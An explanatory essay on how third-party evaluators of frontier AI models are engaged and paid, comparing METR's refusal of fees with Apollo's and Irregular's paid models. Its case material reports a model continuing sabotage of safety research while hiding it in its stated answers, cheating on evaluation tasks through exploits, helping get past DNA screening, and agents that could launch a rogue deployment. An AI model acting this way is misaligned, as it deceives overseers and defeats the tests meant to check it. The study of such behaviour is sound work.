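# Paid and unpaid evaluations of frontier AI models by outside testers

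## How outside tests of frontier models are arranged and paid for

Developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release for dangerous abilities, including helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks and carrying out AI research with little human help. For some of this work, the developer brings in a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Each agreed piece of work is called an engagement. The results often appear in both the evaluator's own report and the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release.

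Outside evaluations of frontier models happen mainly when developers opt in or ask for them, and developers choose and pay their own evaluators, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An evaluator that hopes for repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient, and the dispute over payment is about this conflict of interest. Legislators have begun to require outside audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Illinois law, SB 315, under which large developers must retain a third party every year to audit their compliance, though the developer still does the hiring.

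### The work itself

OpenAI's November 2025 post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* divides its external testing into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to study an open question about what a model can do. OpenAI arranged such evaluations of GPT-5 covering long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking.

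In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outside reviewers assess its methods and results. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking. OpenAI did the retraining itself because few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure, and it shared its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their feedback and published its reasons for not adopting the remaining recommendations.

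For expert probing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. The experts tried biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, sorts outside work by purpose instead. An assessor may confirm the developer's own results, test the same safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The purpose affects how a fee looks. Few people would object to a developer paying a biologist as a consultant to fill a gap in its internal testing. A fee is harder to defend when it goes to someone who is supposed to tell the public whether the developer's conclusion holds up.

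Some engagements involve no testing of a model. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a review of the report. Other engagements give testers access to the developer's internal systems. In an October 2026 update, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a lab that works on safety methods, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most third-party evaluations have given the evaluator no view of the developer's live internal systems.

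### Why the evaluator needs the developer's consent

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, and METR sometimes does so without the developer's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports. Three are labeled "No company involvement", and all three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR produced the other twelve in partnership with the model's developer.

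A partnership gives the evaluator things that a customer cannot buy, including time with the model before its public release and access to a version without safeguards. A test by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, shows why the second matters. In one task, the model had to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the version of OpenAI's model meant for launch refused the task outright. The "railfree" version, which lacks both the outer filters and the learned habit of refusing, found a known but inconvenient way round one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. A tester with only the launch version would not have learned what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal.

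Evaluators also ask for the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research was already under way. OpenAI reports in the system card that the model continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it reasoned about the sabotage in its chain of thought but left it out of what it told the user. Someone who could read only the final answers would have been much less likely to notice the sabotage.

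In exchange, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and has to show that it can keep secrets. The precautions this requires cost money, whoever pays for the evaluation. METR (2026) describes its own in *How We Protect Confidential Information*. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation may see what the model writes. New staff practise keeping secrets under mock questioning, and METR warns them that even confirming they don't have access to a model can reveal something.

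Government evaluators are publicly funded and do not need a fee from the developer, but they still need its consent to test a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 but could not properly check the final configuration that OpenAI released. OpenAI said that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

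### One engagement from invitation to system card

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it published on June 26, 2026, is a good one to follow because both sides wrote about it.

The developer decides whether to bring in outside testers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, provides for third-party evaluation "when available and feasible" if OpenAI deems that a release warrants deeper testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage and scores the framework at 25% on replication by third parties, partly because OpenAI promises only to "work with" them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can also request outside assessments when it examines a particular capability more closely. METR's account of the GPT-5.6 Sol engagement begins after this stage, so it does not cover who approached whom or how they agreed on the scope.

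The next step is the contract. The evaluator signs the non-disclosure agreement, and the two sides agree on any fee the developer will pay. OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline. METR is among those that take none, for reasons related to its independence.

The developer then gives the tester access. For this engagement, METR (2026) lists the final version of the model, the railfree version and the raw chain of thought, along with a guide to OpenAI's Codex software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. A long series of software tasks uses many tokens, the units of text by which developers usually bill their customers. A developer can waive the bill, and METR accepts that kind of help.

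METR's tests mainly measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made this measure almost useless. In one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded them. METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

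The evaluator's own test had not settled the question, so in that last step the evaluator relied partly on evidence from the developer. An unpaid evaluator can depend on the developer for evidence just as a paid one can.

Testers send the text to the developer for review before publication. In this engagement, OpenAI had a contractual right to block publication until it approved the text, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Developers may also see drafts earlier. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, has mentioned an interim report that was sent to OpenAI on August 1st in another engagement.

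OpenAI then summarised METR's report in the system card and linked to the original. The summary fairly conveys the main point, that the model cheated at an unusually high rate and METR did not trust the resulting number. OpenAI left out all three estimates and METR's note on OpenAI's approval right, and added its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. In the same card, OpenAI also summarised tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models. The three testers are a donor-funded nonprofit (METR), a government institute (UK AISI) and a company with investors (Apollo), but OpenAI does not say in any of the summaries who paid for the work.

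### Where the money comes from

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the evaluator a fee for its work. OpenAI says it never makes payment contingent on the results. A developer can also give the evaluator free use of its models through tokens or API credits.

OpenAI and METR classify free model use differently. OpenAI lists API credits as a form of compensation. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and in the same sentence that it uses "significant free tokens". Both descriptions are accurate, but either alone could mislead a reader. By OpenAI's definition, an evaluator may have been compensated for an engagement that METR would call uncompensated. Here, an unpaid engagement means one that the evaluator funds from sources other than the AI company, even if the model use was free.

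Those other sources are mostly donors. METR lists the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, and individuals. It does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, so an evaluator can now raise large sums without charging developers.

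It is less clear whether many evaluators could do the same. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that draws on tax filings, puts Redwood Research's revenue at $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The figures are second-hand, and revenue from large grants can vary widely from year to year without meaning much. Still, Redwood was drawing on its reserves, and an organisation doing that cannot plan far ahead.

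Governments pay for outside tests by running their own institutes, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by funding private evaluators. METR, for example, lists UK AISI among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

The table lists nine evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as a few specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies, and the table uses this classification where no more exact one is available. A dash means that the detail is unresolved, not that the evaluator has declined to disclose it.

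| Evaluator | Legal form | Main income | Charges developers? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Donations | No; accepts free model use | METR; METR |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Seed investment and some philanthropy; fee income not stated | Not stated in its January 2026 announcement | Apollo Research (2026) |
| SecureBio | Private evaluator | — | Not stated in its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol test | *Frontier AI Auditing*; SecureBio |
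| Irregular | Private evaluator | — | — | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Transluce | — | — | — | — |
| Redwood Research | Independent research lab | Contributions | — | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Faculty | Owned by Accenture | — | — | — |
| UK AISI | Government agency | Public money | — | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| US CAISI | Government agency | Public money | — | *Frontier AI Auditing* |

Descriptions of Apollo Research as a nonprofit are out of date. On January 20, 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity it had legally operated under, to become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo argued that demand for its evaluations was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. It raised a seed round led by the investment firm 50Y, and it has reserved board seats for "mission directors"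 who are independent of both the company and its funders. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo.

The new company also has a product arm, which is building tools to monitor AI coding agents and wants firms at the frontier of agent development or use as its first customers. Some of those firms could well be developers whose models Apollo tests. If so, Apollo would have a commercial interest in their goodwill even if it charged nothing for its evaluations, and a table that listed only evaluation fees would not show that interest.

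### A count of 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the closest thing to a survey of how outside tests are arranged and paid for. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 for everyone else, or a little over two per card.

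Different developers often use the same outside evaluators. These evaluators get their funding from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance. The published record includes cases in which an evaluator receives money from a developer whose models it helps to evaluate, which is a conflict of interest. It is unclear how common these cases are.

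This count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a two-month investigation, so the 68% reflects the number of evaluations developers cite, not the effort put into them. It also omits any test that a developer left out of its card. The more serious limit for the question of payment, which the paper acknowledges, is that the map can include only funding that evaluators or funders disclose. The number of evaluators with developer funding is therefore probably higher than the map shows, and it would be higher still if free model use counted as funding.

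## The case for refusing developers' money

METR accepts no fees for any of its risk assessments, which include tests of individual models, reviews of developers' own risk reports and investigations of incidents. It also refuses company funding for its other work and donations from developers' employees.

METR rules out some kinds of funding more firmly than others. It writes that it "does not accept" compensation for assessments and "cannot accept" the employees' donations. On company funding in general, it writes only that it "has not accepted" any, which does not commit it to refusing such funding in the future.

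Refusing fees deals with one conflict of interest. METR's wider policy is to reduce other conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in the reports they affect. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the policy also states that METR has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". "Strives" is vague enough that an outsider could not easily tell when METR had broken that commitment. The promise to disclose is easier to check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes one such disclosure, in which METR said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff.

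### From informal pilots to a ban on employees' donations

Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She left in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she also considered herself one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. She started ARC Evals alone, within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit in December 2023 and took the name METR.

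METR refused payment for its first work with developers, on GPT-4 and Claude, but this gave it little power and no way of warning the public. The developers supplied compute credits and some non-public access. All the work was under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release decision. OpenAI did not let the team fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) or test the version that it eventually deployed. METR later insisted that it had not audited either model and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations.

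The first large sum from independent donors came in October 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND on evaluations for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for work at METR.

METR's rule on donations from developers' employees was looser before the present ban. In an undated fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to such gifts as long as it excluded senior decision-makers and kept the total below half of its funding. Employees of AI companies often hold shares in them, so people who stood to gain from a developer's success could in principle have supplied almost half the budget of an organisation that tested its models.

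### Why an evaluator might turn down a fee

METR argues in *Why donate?* that funding from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy, helps it keep its research accurate, and lets it pursue the research directions it finds most promising. The page does not explain how the funding has these effects.

Suppose an evaluator charges a developer $500,000 for an engagement and expects four engagements a year. If a harsh report ends the relationship, the evaluator loses $2 million a year and may have to lay off the people who wrote it. The developer doesn't need to threaten anything, since the staff can do the sum themselves. An evaluator that charges nothing loses no revenue from the same report. (It may still lose access to the next model, but that is a separate pressure, and refusing a fee does not remove it.)

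Donors' wishes could also bias an evaluator. People who give to METR tend to worry about AI catastrophes, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing to worry about might struggle to raise money from them. This would push its findings towards alarm, whereas a developer's fee would push them towards leniency. METR has published findings that would not help it raise money from worried donors, which gives some reason to think that the push is not overwhelming. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Its randomised trial also found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them, an awkward result for anyone who believes that AI is about to speed up its own development. These two examples can't rule out a subtler bias in which questions METR asks.

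Donor funding makes the most visible difference in the choice of questions. A developer that pays for an engagement usually wants to know about its own model. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked potential donors to fund regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems, along with its other main lines of work. By May 2026, METR had published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information.

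The report examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. It seems unlikely that any of the four companies would have bought this study alone, because it would have been paying for research into its competitors, and the result reflects badly on the whole industry. METR could choose the question without a client, but it still needed all four companies to cooperate to answer it.

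METR has also used this freedom to argue against relying on a service it provides. In January 2025 it published a post arguing that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, since models can be dangerous before their public release. A firm that depended on fees for pre-deployment evaluations would have been criticizing its own product by publishing such a post.

An unpaid evaluator can also decline work more easily, because it loses no income if it walks away from a developer that offers poor access or too little time. When METR explained that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, it wrote that its top priority was the science of evaluation, that it did not need to become an auditor to succeed, and that it would be happy to see others enter the field. An organisation that relied on engagements to meet its payroll could hardly be so willing to see them go to others.

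The reader of a report usually can't tell whether the evaluator went easy on the developer. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the evaluator passes every safe model but also, through honest error, 10% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the reader should be about 91% confident that the model is safe. If the reader suspects that a client relationship has raised that 10% to 30%, the same pass justifies only about 77% confidence.

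Even if the evaluator in this example is entirely honest, its report is less persuasive because the reader has to guess at its motives. This is perhaps the most durable reason for refusing a fee, since it holds even if no developer ever pressures an evaluator and no evaluator ever gives way. The argument assumes that the reader has no other reason to suspect leniency, and METR's critics think they have several.

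### What refusal costs

Barnes mostly discusses the costs in terms of staff. Developers' arguments that their models are safe are becoming more complex and depend increasingly on details of how the models were trained and their safeguards built. METR has to compete with developers to hire people who can judge these arguments. She wrote that METR's output is limited mainly by a shortage of excellent new researchers and engineers. Fundraising limits recruitment to some degree, she wrote, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

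When developers raise salaries, METR's cost of evaluating their models goes up. An evaluator that charged for its work could pass some of the increase on to the developer, but METR has to ask its donors to cover it.

METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But developers can also give their employees shares that may become very valuable. As a nonprofit, METR has no shares to give, and shares in a developer would create the kind of conflict of interest it is trying to avoid.

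METR has stayed small. It had 20 employees soon after it separated from the Alignment Research Center, according to TIME, and about 35 in September 2026, according to SE Gyges, who cites what METR has told the press. SE Gyges doubts that a staff of this size could record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it, because Anthropic employs thousands of people. Money alone would not settle this objection, but an evaluator with dependable fee income could at least plan to hire in proportion to the work. Meanwhile, METR is taking on engagements that use a lot of staff time. Six of its employees now work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which would be roughly one in six of its staff.

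Donors have been generous to METR lately. In November 2025 METR told them that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In the six months to August 2026 it raised $71 million in commitments, more than four times its share of the Audacious Project money. Neither sum measures annual income, because donors often pay out a commitment over several years. For the same reason, Protos's figure of $142 million a year is not a budget. Protos doubled the six-month total, which assumes that donors would commit as much again in the next six months.

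The $71 million comes to about $2 million for each of METR's roughly 35 employees. Even spread over several years, that sum suggests that METR may now find it harder to recruit suitable people than to raise the money to pay them. METR also has many uses for the money besides assessing particular companies. Its plans include studying autonomous capabilities, tracking recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

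METR's ban on employees' donations also excludes some of the people most likely to give, because people who work at frontier developers are often rich and unusually well informed about AI risk. METR can evidently afford this at present, but a less famous evaluator with the same rules could end up with neither clients nor donors. METR's success also does not show that donors would support ten such organisations.

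### What METR does accept

METR has one paying client, the European AI Office, which it advises under a small contract on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. The office is a public body, and METR does not test any models made by it. METR might have some reason to please the office, but that would not be a reason to go easy on a developer. The contract seems to do little to weaken the case for refusing developers' money, though it means METR's income is not purely charitable.

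Free model use is more troublesome because, as SE Gyges points out, tokens are worth cash and are the main product that developers sell. On this view, METR refuses payment in dollars but accepts it in goods. SE Gyges suggests that METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling its tokens, but says it would never do so. No published figure supports this estimate, because METR calls the tokens "significant" without saying what they would cost.

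There are good replies to part of this argument. METR's staff can't take tokens home, and the organisation can't save them or pay salaries with them. The tokens METR uses to test a model are better understood as a cost of the test. If METR paid OpenAI's normal price to run thousands of attempts at a task on an OpenAI model, donors' money would go to the company being tested, and nobody would be better informed. Unreleased models have no normal price, since customers can't buy them.

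These replies do not cover everything METR receives. It uses free tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering", and according to Barnes's appeal, several developers provide free access for research even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. This access subsidizes METR's ordinary work. If a developer withdrew it after a harsh report, METR would have to pay for the access or cut back on research unrelated to the report. This is a milder form of the pressure a client exerts by withholding a fee.

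Barnes acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as one example. The point is harder to dismiss because Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. Whether METR meets that standard depends on how much of its daily work runs on free tokens from Anthropic and how easily it could do without them.

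So free model use weakens METR's claim to independence but doesn't destroy it. METR could repair the damage by accepting free tokens only for evaluations, paying the public price for those it uses in other research and engineering, and publishing the value of what it still receives from each developer. This would cost real money, but METR has just raised $71 million and could probably afford it. Until it does something like this, outsiders can't tell whether the subsidy is negligible or a large part of its budget.

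### The ties to Anthropic's investors and staff

The objection that has drawn the most political attention concerns testers' ties to a developer's investors and staff, not tokens. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of such ties to Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports both the criticism and METR's reply that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

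The reply is relevant but incomplete. In METR's wording for donors, the ban on donations covers only employees of frontier companies, and an investor in Anthropic may be neither an employee nor an executive. It also doesn't address friendships.

Other critics have tried to trace the money, focusing on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker that is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI. SE Gyges says its main funders, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the organisation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was still part of it. SE Gyges accepts that METR appears to have mostly cut that tie, but alleges that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme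 that Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

In a post that drew nearly five million views, the Substack writer Kevin Bass made the broader claim that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund the foundations that support METR. He called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported his claims without verifying them. Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Protos does not identify any direct grant from Coefficient Giving to METR.

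If the $10 million did travel by the route SE Gyges describes, and is part of the $71 million, it would be about 14% of the total. For it to make METR lenient, the original funders would have to care enough about Anthropic's share price to want a favourable report, and METR would have to believe that the funders could cut off future money through RAND if they did not get one. This is possible, but much more speculative than the ordinary concern that a developer unhappy with a report will hire someone else next time. The funders may also have wanted a severe evaluator, since the grant was meant to reduce the risks of AI.

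METR's personal ties to developers, which it disclosed itself, deserve more concern. A researcher may hesitate to embarrass a friend whether or not the friend's employer is paying. SE Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under such rules. That standard may be too strict for a young field in which most qualified people have worked, studied or lived near one another. Barnes came from OpenAI, and she argues for hiring people who might otherwise work at developers, which makes more such ties likely.

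METR could deal with some of this by keeping staff off engagements that involve close friends or former colleagues, and by reporting each recusal. SE Gyges proposes that METR also hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR would then be paying its own auditor, but it has 35 people, so the fee would be small and the auditor would have little to lose by being harsh.

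## The case for charging developers a market fee

Unlike METR, which refuses developers' fees, Apollo Research asks for them. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and says it generally requests "a fair market value" from the parties it works for. It intends to do so until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising". Apollo therefore defends fees as the best arrangement for now and leaves open what might replace them.

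Fair market value usually means the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on when neither is forced to make a deal. A developer that pays far more than this is giving the evaluator a gift, while one that pays far less leaves someone else to fund much of the test. Outsiders can't check whether Apollo's fees meet the standard, because they don't know what such work normally costs. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the agreement's terms as confidential, so an evaluator that signed such a contract could not reveal its fee without permission.

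### Apollo's four rules

Apollo has published four rules from its internal policy on conflicts of interest. The first is to refuse work if the payment depends on the outcome. For example, a developer can't offer Apollo a bonus for a clean report or hold back half the fee until Apollo declares the model safe. This is probably the easiest rule to keep, since it's easy to tell whether a contract contains such a clause.

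Apollo also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without this rule, a developer could pay a modest fee for an evaluation and then give Apollo ten times as much for general research. The rule became more important in January 2026, when Apollo became a company with shares to sell. As worded, the rule would stop OpenAI from buying those shares, but it would not stop an investment fund that owned part of OpenAI from doing so. METR's critics complain about a similar indirect tie to Anthropic.

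Apollo's next rule is that staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on evaluations of that developer. Suppose an Apollo researcher owns $200,000 of Anthropic shares from a previous job. A damaging report on Claude could cost that researcher money, whatever Apollo earned from the engagement. But the same researcher could apparently still evaluate OpenAI, a competitor, where the shares would be a reason to be too harsh. The rule doesn't mention friendships, which METR discloses.

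Finally, Apollo declines work that would misrepresent its research or results. For instance, a developer might commission one narrow test so that it could advertise that outside experts had found its model safe. Apollo would have to foresee this before accepting the job, but developers write their summaries after the testing is done. OpenAI left METR's three time-horizon estimates out of the GPT-5.6 Sol system card after METR had already done the work. A rule about which jobs to accept is therefore mostly useful for deciding whether to take later work.

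None of the four rules addresses a tester's hope of being hired again, because a developer that pays a fixed fee for one test can still choose whom to pay for the next.

### Why the developer should bear the cost

The moral argument for charging is that a developer chooses to build a model, earns the revenue from it and exposes other people to whatever it can do, so the developer should pay for testing it. If a foundation pays to test the model's dangers, a charity is covering part of the cost of a commercial product. Economists generally want companies to bear such costs, because a company that can pass them to others has too little reason to avoid them. With a fee, a model that needs six weeks of testing for biological and hacking risks costs its developer more to release than one that needs three days.

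Fee income also grows with the amount of work. Suppose an evaluator receives $5 million a year from donors and each engagement costs $500,000. It can afford ten engagements, whether developers release ten models or thirty. If developers cover that cost instead, thirty engagements bring in $15 million, and the evaluator can try to hire enough people to do them. It may not find them, since METR reports a shortage of suitable researchers even with plenty of donations. In late 2025 Apollo was recruiting engineers to run a testing campaign every couple of weeks on models from the major developers, which is a lot to ask a donor to fund indefinitely.

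Each engagement may also get bigger. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model will not be enough to tell whether it is scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. It wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", which would cover intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received in training and how the developer responded to warning signs. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to an engagement of this scale. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Someone has to fund that work, which is equivalent to two years of one person's labour.

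Donors might pay for evaluations, but they can also stop, as Redwood Research seems to have found. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for this work as unpredictable and too small to sustain the field as it grows. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, similarly said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model".

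It is less obvious that fees make an evaluator independent of a few powerful funders. A firm that tests only frontier models may have half a dozen serious customers. If it replaces three foundations with three developers, it has just as few sources of income, and the new ones care much more about its findings, since most foundations lose nothing when a particular model does badly. Apollo says it wants the field to model itself on larger, well-established industries, but a firm in an industry such as accounting can have thousands of clients and survive losing almost any one of them.

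The moral argument also has a gap. It supports making developers bear the cost of testing, but not making each developer pay its own tester. The plan in Tech Policy Press would have frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first tranche. A government levy could achieve a similar result. Either way, the companies that create the risk would still pay, but an evaluator's income would depend less on pleasing the companies it tests.

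This may be the kind of mechanism Apollo means by an "ideal state". Until one exists, an evaluator that accepts this reasoning still has to choose between donations and direct fees. The moral argument therefore supports Apollo's policy only until someone builds a working alternative, as Apollo itself concedes.

### Why a developer would want to pay

OpenAI offers compensation to every assessor, whatever the results, and says it does so because it wants outside assessment to be "well-funded and sustainable". It also lists stable funding among the things effective evaluators need.

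A developer also has selfish reasons to pay. An evaluator may find a problem while there is still time to fix it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the developer decides whether to release the model. Outside firms can also fill gaps in a developer's expertise, which the Frontier Model Forum thinks are most likely in highly specialised or classified subjects. A developer that needs a virologist for a few weeks each year would rather pay an outside firm for one than employ one permanently.

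The need for credibility also gives a developer some reason not to interfere with its evaluators. OpenAI hopes that outside assessments will build trust in its own testing and protect it from "self-confirmation", but a favourable report is worth little if everyone thinks the developer pressured the people who wrote it. However, the developer only needs the public to believe that the evaluator is independent, and when the contract is confidential, the public can't easily tell whether that is true.

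Developers also depend on evaluators staying in business. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) found that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Demand has risen since then. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that, according to NPR, includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A shortage of evaluators would make that pledge harder to keep, and fees are one way to relieve the shortage.

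OpenAI's practice of offering money to all evaluators is better than paying only some, which would look like a reward for the friendly ones. It would be more reassuring if OpenAI also said who had accepted. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs together as "independent third party labs" that had helped it check the risks of its models, including o3. METR takes no fees, while Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, earns revenue from OpenAI.

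### Irregular and other commercial evaluators

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they withstand them. Its founders are unusually open about who pays them. In Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, they said they had revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic and did research with both. Calcalist lists the UK government as another client.

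Developers pay Irregular, but it is unclear how much they pay it to test a model. In September 2025 Irregular (2025) announced that it had reached "millions in annual revenue", which SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* reported as the company's own claim. Calcalist gives no price for any engagement and doesn't separate evaluation fees from other income.

Irregular announced at the same time that it had raised $80 million from investors. If "millions" means less than $10 million, investors had put in at least eight times a year's revenue, for a company with 25 employees. They must expect it to grow a great deal. Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, describes "much room to grow" in *Partnering with Irregular*. A company in this position has reason to sell more to the developers it already works with, and a severe report could make those sales harder.

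Irregular's work already goes beyond testing. According to Sequoia, customers value it for designing defences as well as for spotting possible misuse. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions a white paper that the company wrote with Anthropic on confidential inference, a way of running a model while keeping its data secret even from the operator of the hardware. If Anthropic used defences that Irregular had helped design, and then hired Irregular to test them, Irregular would be assessing its own work.

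Commercial security testing is nevertheless an old and respectable business. A bank that hires people to break into its network wants them to succeed, because the bank will suffer if a criminal finds a weakness first. A developer has the same incentive when Irregular looks for ways to steal its model. The incentive is weaker when Irregular measures how much a model could help someone attack a hospital, because the hospital would bear most of the harm, while a high result might force the developer to delay a release or restrict a product. A fee from the developer is therefore easier to defend for the first kind of test than for the second, even when the same people run both.

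Scale AI, another commercial evaluator, announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that it would develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Developers of any size could have Scale run the tests on their models and could choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued that this would save governments from building their own expensive testing facilities. The arrangement would also let a developer keep a bad result private, and rules about contingent payment would not prevent that.

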